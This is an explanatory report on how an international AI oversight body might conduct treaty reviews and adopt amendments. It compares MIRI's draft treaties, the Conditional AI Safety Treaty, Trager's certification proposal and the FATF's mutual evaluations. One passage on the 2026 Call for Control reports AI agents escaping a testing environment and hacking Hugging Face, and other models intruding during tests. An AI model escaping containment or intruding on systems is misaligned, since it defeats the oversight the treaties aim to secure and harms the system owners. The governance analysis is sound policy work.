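# How an international AI oversight body would run treaty reviews and put amendments into effect

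## What a treaty review involves, and where AI agreements stand

An international AI oversight body would serve or supervise a treaty on artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no such body oversees frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and no treaty on frontier AI is in force. Several governments have proposed such a body, and its designers could learn from decades of treaties on other subjects.

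One of the oversight body's main jobs would be to run treaty reviews, which are scheduled examinations of whether a treaty is working and whether it should change. Reviews can be far apart when the subject changes slowly. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, hold theirs every five years. That interval would be too long for AI. Five years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

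### The basic terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. Usually a state's representative first signs the text. The state later ratifies it, formally consenting to the obligations, normally after a vote in parliament or some other domestic approval. A party is a state, or an organisation such as the European Union, that has given this consent to a treaty now in force. A signatory is not a party until it ratifies, and some never do. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for the United States in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

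Companies build the frontier AI models, but they cannot become parties to a treaty. A treaty would apply to OpenAI or Google only through laws that its parties passed at home, so a review would have to examine both what governments enacted and what developers then did.

The conference of the parties is the meeting of all parties to a treaty and is usually the treaty's highest decision-making organ. Some conferences vote, but many work by consensus, which means that a decision is adopted only if no party formally objects, so one party can block it. Between meetings, the secretariat, a permanent staff under an appointed head, collects reports, prepares documents and organises the next conference. It normally has no vote. The oversight body is the whole institution, including the secretariat, whatever its powers.

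An amendment is a formal change to the treaty's text. It usually binds only the parties that accept it, so it can leave some states under the new text and others under the old one. Many treaties therefore put the details most likely to become outdated in an annex, which the parties can revise by a faster procedure. A revision to the annex is a technical change. In an AI treaty, an annex could set the capability level at which a model must be tested, but adding a duty to admit foreign evaluators would almost certainly require an amendment.

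Drafters can also split the treaty into a framework convention, which contains general aims and procedures, and separate agreements, called protocols, which the parties add as they settle particular questions. States did this on climate change, with a convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that members should consider the same approach for AI, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a convention that states could adopt quickly, followed by protocols on the most urgent issues, including public safety and security. A review under such a system might lead to a new protocol and leave the original text unchanged.

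### Six steps of a review

Treaties arrange their reviews differently, but the work comes down to six steps.

1. Collect data. Governments send in self-reports, their own accounts of how they have carried out the treaty. Inspectors could add what they find on site, and independent evaluators could add results from testing models. The product is a record of what governments and developers have done since the last review. Many governments would struggle to supply their share. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

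2. Assess it. Assessors ask whether each party has met its obligations and whether the obligations still fit the technology. The two answers can differ. Every party might comply with a rule on models above a certain size after developers had learnt to get the same capabilities from smaller ones. This step produces findings, which could come from secretariat staff, from a scientific panel, or from experts sent by other governments in a mutual evaluation.

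3. Draft a report. The secretariat usually holds the pen, though a chair or a committee of governments may take it. The drafters turn the findings into a document that ministers can act on, with options for change.

4. Convene the parties. The secretariat circulates the report and an agenda, and the conference meets. At the least this yields a record of where each government stands. A calendar can fix the date, or an event can trigger the meeting. An AI treaty might need both, since a developer can release a new model a month after a conference closes.

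5. Decide on changes. In nearly all treaties this power belongs to the parties, whatever the staff recommend. They may adopt an amendment or a technical change, give the secretariat new instructions, or fail to agree on anything.

6. Guide and check implementation. An adopted amendment has no effect until enough governments ratify it and, where necessary, change their own laws. Secretariat staff can write guidance, help regulators who lack expertise and chase late ratifications. Inspectors or other governments can check the results, and what they find becomes the first data for the next review.

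The United Nations already has arrangements that resemble parts of this process. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In remarks published by the UN, he said that a scientific panel would provide evidence and that the Dialogue should provide direction. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) reports that the panel, a group of 40 researchers, had just released its first assessment. The UN therefore has a meeting and a rough equivalent of an assessor, but nothing that corresponds to deciding on changes or checking implementation, because there is no frontier AI treaty to change or implement.

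### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made the most prominent request for a new institution on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Their short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), followed several accidents that summer. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that OpenAI had admitted in July that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, and that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed intrusions by their own models during tests.

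The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations for common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents, and help for countries in every region to obtain expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

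The wording is looser than some of the coverage suggests. The Swiss report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but the signed text includes neither. An institution can enable verification by sending inspectors, or merely by publishing a common test for national regulators to apply. Støre seems to favour a strong institution: he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the text, which the leaders of nineteen other countries also signed, does not include that comparison.

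Of the six steps, the Call covers data, assessment and the convening of states. It does not provide for scheduled reviews or set out how states would adopt or carry out changes. Before states could be convened, someone would have to define the capability thresholds and establish that a model has crossed one, and nobody has done either. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement specifies no thresholds, creates no agency and is not binding.

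The President of the Republic of Finland's launch list of signatories has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all absent at launch. The statement stayed open for signature, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit in November, Gill put the total at 32 states and the Commission. That total does not show which twelve states were added, or whether France is one of them.

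The mistake is easy to make because France promoted two initiatives that autumn. President Emmanuel Macron supported creating an international AI organisation, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. On 9 November he launched a separate text, the Paris Call. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it at once, along with companies and civil society groups, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Companies can sign alongside governments because the text is a declaration, not a treaty. Its signatories promise to create a framework for evaluating risks, publish the non-sensitive results in a common format, and improve early warning of incidents. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the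 AI* (2026) noted.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticized the September initiative more sharply. According to cash.ch, he told reporters that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He argued that the European Union and the United States could act sooner by enforcing their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. He is probably right about the delay, which is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but his argument does not show that national enforcement would be enough. EU or US enforcement would give other governments no agreed way to learn what had gone wrong or to revise a common rule afterwards.

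### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. At the summit, Guterres called on member states to develop, within the next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight, as HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reported.

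His statements differ on how firm the deadline is. At the closing press conference, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX. Governments could do that by November 2027 without agreeing on any text.

The plans for oversight are no clearer. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* listed what the framework should contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. The list includes oversight of models but not judging whether governments have kept their commitments, which is the main purpose of a treaty review. Guterres did not name an institution to do either job.

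Before the summit, Gill said the framework would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres likewise said he was not proposing a single model for all countries. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that his opening speech mentioned comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. These would be useful even without a treaty, because assessors can do little with test results from thirty countries if each country has tested for something different.

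Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the hosts' closing declaration a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres had proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with initial pledges of about three billion dollars, but the declaration names no donors. He leaves office at the end of December 2026 and said he would press the matter with his successor, whom member states had not yet chosen when he spoke.

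Neither the Call for Control nor the Bridgetown appeal creates a body or binds anyone. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not set up a testing regime for frontier models.

### The United States and China

The American government opposes global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly in September that Washington would resist any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance, The Irish Times reported. When Trump met Xi Jinping that week, they agreed on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents, but Trump said afterwards that he did not want closer cooperation because the United States was well ahead.

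China did not sign the Call at its launch either, but it is not hostile to oversight through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for an early "consensus-based global governance framework". Under consensus, China could block any change that a review recommended. China has also promoted its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, interprets the body's founding on 29 July 2026 as part of China's effort to carry the AI race beyond its borders.

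A treaty without the United States and China could still hold reviews, but the reviewers would have little direct access to the companies that matter most. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron proposed that governments make acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of access to their markets. That might bring in a company that wants European customers, but it would not bring in Washington or Beijing. According to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026), Britain can use its G20 presidency to pursue global guardrails but needs both governments' support.

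### Three views of how strong the body should be

Supporters of a strong institution want an agency whose own inspectors and technical staff could check developers' claims. A more moderate proposal is a body that compares each country's laws and practice with agreed standards, while national regulators deal with the companies. Under the most cautious design, governments run the reviews themselves, and a small secretariat organises meetings and circulates papers. The parties would still decide on amendments under all three, so the disagreement is mainly about who collects the data, who assesses it and who checks implementation.

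## The case for an agency with its own inspectors and technical staff

A few companies hold most of the facts that reviewers of an AI treaty would need, including how much computing power went into a model, what it did in testing, and what went wrong afterwards. Under a treaty that relied on self-reports, reviewers would see only what a company told its government and the government chose to pass on. Both might leave things out. A company has trade secrets to protect. A government may not want its rivals to learn how capable its companies' models are, and may be even less willing to reveal that it let a company break the rules.

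Inspectors who worked for all the treaty parties could examine AI laboratories directly. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can do this. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models before release, but the companies take part voluntarily, and other governments get no comparable assurance. Accascina cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. That agency's inspectors can be kept out, and in November 2026 they still lacked access to important sites in Iran, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). But when inspectors cannot get in, the other parties at least know that the inspection is incomplete.

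Supporters of a strong agency also argue that the rules must change more often than diplomats meet. One example is a limit on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires developers to report any run above 10²². *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁴ run with about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years, and with less than 10²² after a little more than four, when it would no longer have to report the run. If the treaty's review conference met every five years, the limit would stop working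 before the first review.

The estimate is an average of uneven progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced roughly two years' worth of savings at once. A treaty that also restricted research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, might slow the trend, but someone would still have to measure whether it had.

Diplomats could manage a yearly revision of the compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft treaty under which states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. But Heim and Koessler want revisions as often as every couple of months, according to a survey of such proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). At that pace, permanent staff would have to do most of the work.

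### The International Superintelligence Agency

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at every mental task. The book's website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The drafters call the text illustrative and admit they are not well versed in international law.

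One need not accept the ban to learn from the institution that would enforce it, since a milder treaty could have the same agency and a higher limit. Under Article III, the International Superintelligence Agency has three organs, which the drafters modelled on those of the chemical weapons treaty's organisation:

- The Conference of the Parties meets at least once a year, with one vote for each party. It sets overall policy, adopts the budget, elects ten members of the Executive Council and revises the annexes when the Council recommends it.
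- The Executive Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and the ten elected ones, who serve for two years. It approves challenge inspections (visits to a site where someone suspects a violation), appoints the agency's Director-General and accepts or rejects the secretariat's proposals. No member has a veto.
- The Technical Secretariat, which the Director-General leads, tracks chips, checks what their owners use them for, monitors restricted research and tests models. It also proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards.

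The agency could check parties' reports for itself. Each party would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would update the register every 90 days. Agency staff could visit the sites. Before any training run using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the party would send the agency the training code and give its staff supervised access to the data. The staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying behaviour.

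The drafters' text would in effect require developers to get a licence, although their notes describe the arrangement as reporting without approval. The agency can refuse a run if it does not get enough access to the data, and its silence for 30 days "constitutes approval".

### How the agency would change a limit

Suppose a company reports a run of 5 × 10²² FLOP. The secretariat lets it proceed and later tests the finished model, as Article XIII allows. The staff find that it can do what only a 10²⁴ FLOP model could do three years earlier. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can lower the limit the same day for thirty days. Keeping the new limit longer requires the Executive Council's approval. Council members have 24 hours to seek consensus, and if they fail, a simple majority of those present and voting decides.

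Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to adopt a new limit. With everyone present, the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. That limit would then bind American companies even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France had all opposed it. Article III also does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing an emergency change after it lapses, although two thirds of the Council could respond by dismissing the Director-General.

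The parties would hold a review conference in Geneva three years after the treaty came into force, and every three years after that. By then the agency might have changed the technical rules several times, so the delegates would mainly judge how it had used its powers and whether the treaty itself needed to change. They might have little information to base this on, because the agency may give parties a summary of its test results but keeps information about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation or the Director-General thinks disclosure is necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Article XIV sets the place and interval of the review but doesn't assign anyone to write a report for it, even though the treaty creates an agency with seven divisions.

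### Two conflicts in the draft

The first conflict concerns technical changes. Under Article III, the Conference controls the annexes, acting on the Council's recommendation. Under Article XIV, however, the secretariat can change "specific definitions and implementation methods" with a majority of the Council and without the Conference. The two powers overlap because several definitions, including that of an AI chip, are left for an annex to complete.

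A lawyer could reconcile the articles by where a rule is written. The Conference would revise anything in an annex, while the secretariat and Council would change figures in the articles themselves, such as the 10²⁴ limit. This reading stays close to the wording, but it makes the main text easier to change than the annexes, the reverse of normal practice. It is also fragile, because the drafters expect that a real treaty might leave many of these numbers out of its main text. If negotiators moved the limit to an annex, they would transfer the power to change it from the Council to the Conference, perhaps without meaning to.

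It makes more sense to divide the work by subject. The secretariat and Council would handle technical definitions wherever they appear, and the Conference would keep the annexes on institutional matters, such as Annex A on the distribution of Council seats. At a review, the parties would then mostly look back at technical changes already in force, and their main remedies would be to set a different general policy or elect different Council members. If the work were instead divided by where a provision appears in the treaty, the parties could debate and adopt many technical changes at the review conference itself.

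The other conflict is about consent to amendments. Any party may propose an amendment, but at least a third of the parties must support considering it. Article XIV then requires all parties to accept it, "with no negative votes". But under the next paragraph, a change is approved if the Council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days.

These provisions fit together if the 90-day rule is a way to get unanimous acceptance. The phrase about negative votes suggests that a party accepts an amendment by not objecting, which is a form of tacit acceptance. Every party would keep its veto but would have to use it within the 90 days. An amendment that came out of a review could take effect about three months after the Council endorsed it, and a government could no longer delay it by doing nothing. Governments that need a vote in parliament would struggle to meet the deadline, and some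 would probably object just to gain time.

Tacit acceptance is a better interpretation of the 90-day rule than the alternative, which is that the rule covers only technical changes. The alternative has some support, because the rule closely resembles the chemical weapons treaty's procedure for technical changes, and the paragraph refers to "changes" where the others refer to amendments. But it would let any single party block a technical change, although Article III lets a Council majority adopt one. It would also require every party to explicitly accept an amendment before it took effect, so in a treaty with 150 parties, an amendment produced by a review could be accepted by 149 and still bind nobody. The drafters also say in their notes that the chemical weapons treaty's distinction between amendments and technical changes "could be added" to their text, which suggests it is not already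 there. Negotiators should still write the tacit acceptance rule down clearly, including the date from which the 90 days run.

The drafters deliberately made amendment difficult to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires a majority of its parties to approve an amendment and has never been amended. Their unanimity rule is stricter, and it would make the treaty as hard to tighten as to weaken. It also doesn't protect the limits, because the secretariat and a bare majority of the Council could raise the 10²⁴ figure as easily as lower it.

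### MIRI's later draft

The revised text that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 (Scher et al.) avoids both conflicts by taking most of the parties out of the decision. It has no Conference of the Parties. The Executive Council consists at first of the United States and China, which decide by consensus, and each can veto the proposals of a new Coalition Technical Body. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them, whether or not the other parties do. Those parties can recommend amendments at a review conference every three years, but the Council need not adopt them.

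A party that disliked an amendment could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but would first have to disable or surrender its large chip clusters. Few treaties let two members rewrite the obligations of all the others, and it is hard to see why India or France would join on those terms.

The technical body would still monitor declared facilities and test models, but the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort built on their intelligence services, and the technical body would give them everything it received. A challenge inspection would need the consent of both governments, whereas the earlier draft required only a majority of the Council. Either government could therefore refuse an inspection of its own laboratories, the ones that matter most.

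Scher and colleagues say they wanted to centralise only the functions that must be centralised, such as setting the limits. This option had already appeared in the notes to the earlier draft, for governments that would not trust a stronger agency. The new version is more realistic about whose agreement a treaty needs. But everyone outside the Council would lose much of the benefit of inspectors, because the facts would again come from the two governments with the most to hide.

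The November text is still the institute's example agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presented it that way in May, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings in July. They concede in the abstract that the political will does not yet exist.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would give the technical decisions to existing officials. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in March 2025, relies on a network of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and several other governments set up to study and test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. Unlike MIRI's drafts, the treaty would let developers train models above the threshold, but only under supervision. The institutes would test each model during development, with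 access to its internal workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

This arrangement would be quicker to set up than a new agency. The British and American institutes had already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. However, because of security clearance and access, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. The American institute would then be the main source on American models, and a review would still depend on what one government was willing to share. China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, although other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

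Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, while governments handle enforcement. But their recommendations do not include a review conference or a rule for settling disagreements between institutes. If the British institute wanted to lower the threshold and the American one did not, nobody would have the authority to decide.

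### Would states delegate this much?

The main objection to a strong agency is that governments will not hand over so much power, and the United States has the most to lose by doing so. President Trump has already rejected global control of AI. Under the first MIRI draft, he would have to accept limits on American companies that other countries had approved by vote, and let an agency with staff from every party, including China, read those companies' training code. The draft restricts what the staff may copy or disclose, but that would do little to reassure a security service.

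The drafters concede in their notes that governments might find such delegation politically impossible, or might doubt that the agency could stay independent of its most powerful members. They reply that technical experts, in turn, may not trust politicians to settle difficult technical questions or to keep up as the technology changes. They also point out that the Council keeps control, because no emergency change can last more than thirty days without a majority. They accept that "many other arrangements could also work".

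This is a good argument that delegation would be useful, but it does not explain why a government would agree to it. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders would find the political will if they understood how extreme the risks were. That may be true, but it makes the agency depend on a change of mind that the accidents of summer 2026 did not produce in Washington. MIRI argues separately that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect dangerous development in countries that refuse to join, but this coalition would need to include the United States.

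Governments sometimes let officials revise AI thresholds. The EU's AI Act does so, as Scholefield and colleagues note. President Biden's executive order on AI also did, until President Trump revoked it, and a Californian bill would have if the governor had not vetoed it. All three left a legislature able to overrule the officials, whereas the agency's Director-General would answer to fifteen governments. Most of those governments have no frontier developers and would lose little from a stricter limit.

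The decisions are also less technical than the drafters imply. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues surveyed would begin regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better measurement would narrow that range, but part of the disagreement is about how much risk to tolerate and how much economic benefit to give up, which testing does not settle. The British institute has cautioned that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. Staff can report what a model did in a test, but governments will reasonably want to make the final decision on whether the result justifies stopping a company.

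The case for giving an agency inspectors is stronger than the case for letting its staff change the rules, and a treaty could do the first without the second. Governments have accepted monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency at more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, although the agency cannot rewrite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agency could likewise inspect, test and recommend new limits, and leave the parties to adopt them. The parties would need a way to adopt them within months, because even a correct limit would take effect too late if they had to wait three years for a conference.

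## The case for a body that assesses governments against agreed standards

An oversight body could learn a good deal about AI safety by assessing governments instead of inspecting companies' laboratories. Its assessors would check whether a country has passed the laws it promised and whether its regulator has the staff and powers to enforce them. The regulator would still see training code and test results but would not share them with foreign officials. Such a body would also be quicker to create than an inspectorate, because governments can agree to assess one another without ratifying a treaty.

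Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made this case in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope that the United States and China will soon accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In the meantime, he wants governments to found a standard-setting organisation by a declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting. He thinks they could build it within months.

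### Trager's proposal

The members would agree on safety standards and then write them into national law. The standards could ban companies from deploying models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require them to accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations. They could also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next generation of AI with little human involvement. Governments would have to ensure that companies did this only under strict supervision and could stop it.

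The organisation would certify the countries that met the standards and name those that did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries, and withhold chips, cloud services and the most capable models. Even a few members could do a lot of damage to an uncertified country this way. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, South Korea could refuse to sell memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials.

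Assessors would check adoption of the standards mainly by reading laws, with some data from computing providers and developers. He argues that nobody needs to visit California to find out whether the American government requires companies to report AI incidents, because statutes and executive orders are public. After a serious incident, members would revise the standards at once. He cites the precedent of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, which adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

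At first there would be no treaty text to amend, so a review would produce a revised standard, and each member would change its own law to put it into effect. This makes the decision fast but does not speed up legislation in each country.

### The 2023 design

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which had two co-authors from Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. In the version it outlines, a certified government would have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms. MIRI's first draft treaty would ban training runs above the same FLOP threshold, whereas this proposal would allow them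 with a licence.

The paper's best argument for certifying governments is that domestic regulators would then scrutinise the most advanced firms, which would keep those firms' secrets within the country. International staff doing the same work would probably learn techniques that rival states want, and some might pass them on.

The problem remains because someone must still set the compute threshold, which requires knowing how efficient the best algorithms have become. Trager and colleagues answer that officials could estimate this from each model's training compute and benchmark scores, without seeing the algorithms. They admit that other standards would need knowledge that leading states will not share. The organisation might then have to consider a standard that one government recommended without explaining why it was necessary.

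The proposal also requires a government to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Normally each state hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator. Under this rule, the punishment would follow by default, and states would have to organise to prevent it. The weakness is that if one large market left, others could follow, and the arrangement might collapse.

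The proposed timetable calls for agreement on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, but writing the standards is a separate job. A declaration could therefore create the body quickly but leave it without standards for assessing governments.

### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews a country

The task force is the closest working model. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, as Trager recounts. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Its main method is mutual evaluation, a six-part process carried out by experts from other governments.

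1. The standards. Forty recommendations set out what governments should do, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. They are not a treaty, and each country writes its own law.

2. Evaluation of the law. The visiting experts compare the country's rules with each recommendation and give one of four ratings, from compliant to non-compliant.

3. Evaluation of effectiveness. The team visits the country, interviews officials and banks, and judges whether the system works in practice. It uses eleven "immediate outcomes", one of which is whether the authorities actually investigate and prosecute launderers. Again there are four ratings, from high to low.

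4. Plenary discussion. The government comments on a draft. The members then debate the findings at a plenary meeting, adopt the report and publish it.

5. Follow-up reports. The government reports on how it has dealt with its failings, more often if the results were poor. It can ask for a higher rating where it has changed the law.

6. The lists. A country with serious failings can go on the grey list, which means that it has agreed to an action plan and the task force is monitoring its progress. The black list is for the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, and members must treat business with those countries as high-risk.

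South Africa went onto the grey list in February 2023 with 22 items to fix and came off in October 2025, 32 months later. That is a respectable time for fixing a country's controls on money laundering, but a frontier AI developer could release several generations of models in the same period.

The full cycle is slower still, since the task force now aims to evaluate each country about every six years. An AI body could instead start with the few countries that have frontier developers or very large data centres, evaluate those every year, and leave most of the world for later.

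Shlomit Wagman, who formerly chaired the task force's Risk Group, thinks finance is a better analogy for AI than nuclear weapons. States ran nuclear programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, published in *Fortune*, Wagman (2026) credits the task force's system with changing behaviour without decades of treaty ratification. She is not a neutral judge, because she helped design the standards, although she calls the result "far from perfect". She also goes further than Trager by proposing independent panels that would assess companies as well as states.

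### What happens to countries on the lists

Trager considers the task force especially effective at changing what states do, and he attributes this to banks. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments. Many banks therefore stop doing business in a listed country altogether.

There is some evidence that listing leads governments to legislate sooner. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime in line with the standards sooner than unlisted ones. She argues that banks and investors use the list as information about risk, which would make it most powerful against countries that compete for foreign money.

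The financial effects are less certain. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used data from SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. It found that countries on the grey list received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Kida and Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, found a much larger effect. It used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

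That figure may overstate the effect of listing, because the task force lists countries for their weak institutions, which put off investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to select control variables, which reduces the problem but cannot remove it. Morse's result is more useful for designing a review because it concerns what a review is meant to change, though a new law does not necessarily reduce terrorist financing.

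It is also doubtful that much of this would carry over to AI. Thousands of banks enforce the financial lists to avoid fines, whereas an AI list would depend on a few governments refusing export licences and blocking imports. Those governments could coordinate more easily than banks, but a powerful country could also pressure them more easily.

### Would governments trust one another's experts?

Mutual evaluation depends on officials being willing to criticise a government that may later evaluate theirs. Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen (2019), in *Fears of Peers?*, surveyed and interviewed participants in five systems of review among states. They found that the pressure on governments varied considerably between the five, depending on how the institution organised the review and whether participants accepted that others could put pressure on them. Neither the subject under review nor the participants'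 expertise explained the difference.

Designers can choose the body's assessment procedure, which is fairly encouraging. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention offers a useful rule. As an article in IPS Journal explains, its members approve a country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so the government under assessment can dispute the findings but cannot block them alone.

The same article, by a former OECD chief of staff, raises a problem that procedure will not solve. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members are officials with roughly the same job. AI has no equivalent group, since few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. If one government sends a safety researcher, another a trade official and a third a diplomat, they may struggle to agree on what makes a regulator competent. Governments would probably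 have to make a national office responsible for frontier AI before mutual evaluation could work well.

### Good laws and poor enforcement

A government can pass a good law and then ignore it. The Financial Action Task Force's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put the task force's recommendations into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet 97 per cent of the countries assessed scored only low or moderate on whether banks and other businesses were taking effective preventive measures. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) warns that criminals could use AI to find and exploit the weakest jurisdictions. AI developers could similarly train models in countries where the law looks strict but the regulator never inspects them.

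Trager's California example is therefore too optimistic. Reading the law shows whether a duty to report incidents exists, but not whether companies comply or whether anyone reads the reports. In the United States, it may not even show how the government is regulating. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. An assessor who read only the statutes would have missed them.

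The assessor would also have to decide how to treat the voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed with President Trump in September. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They might well keep these promises, but because they can withdraw them, a strict assessor could not count them as legal duties.

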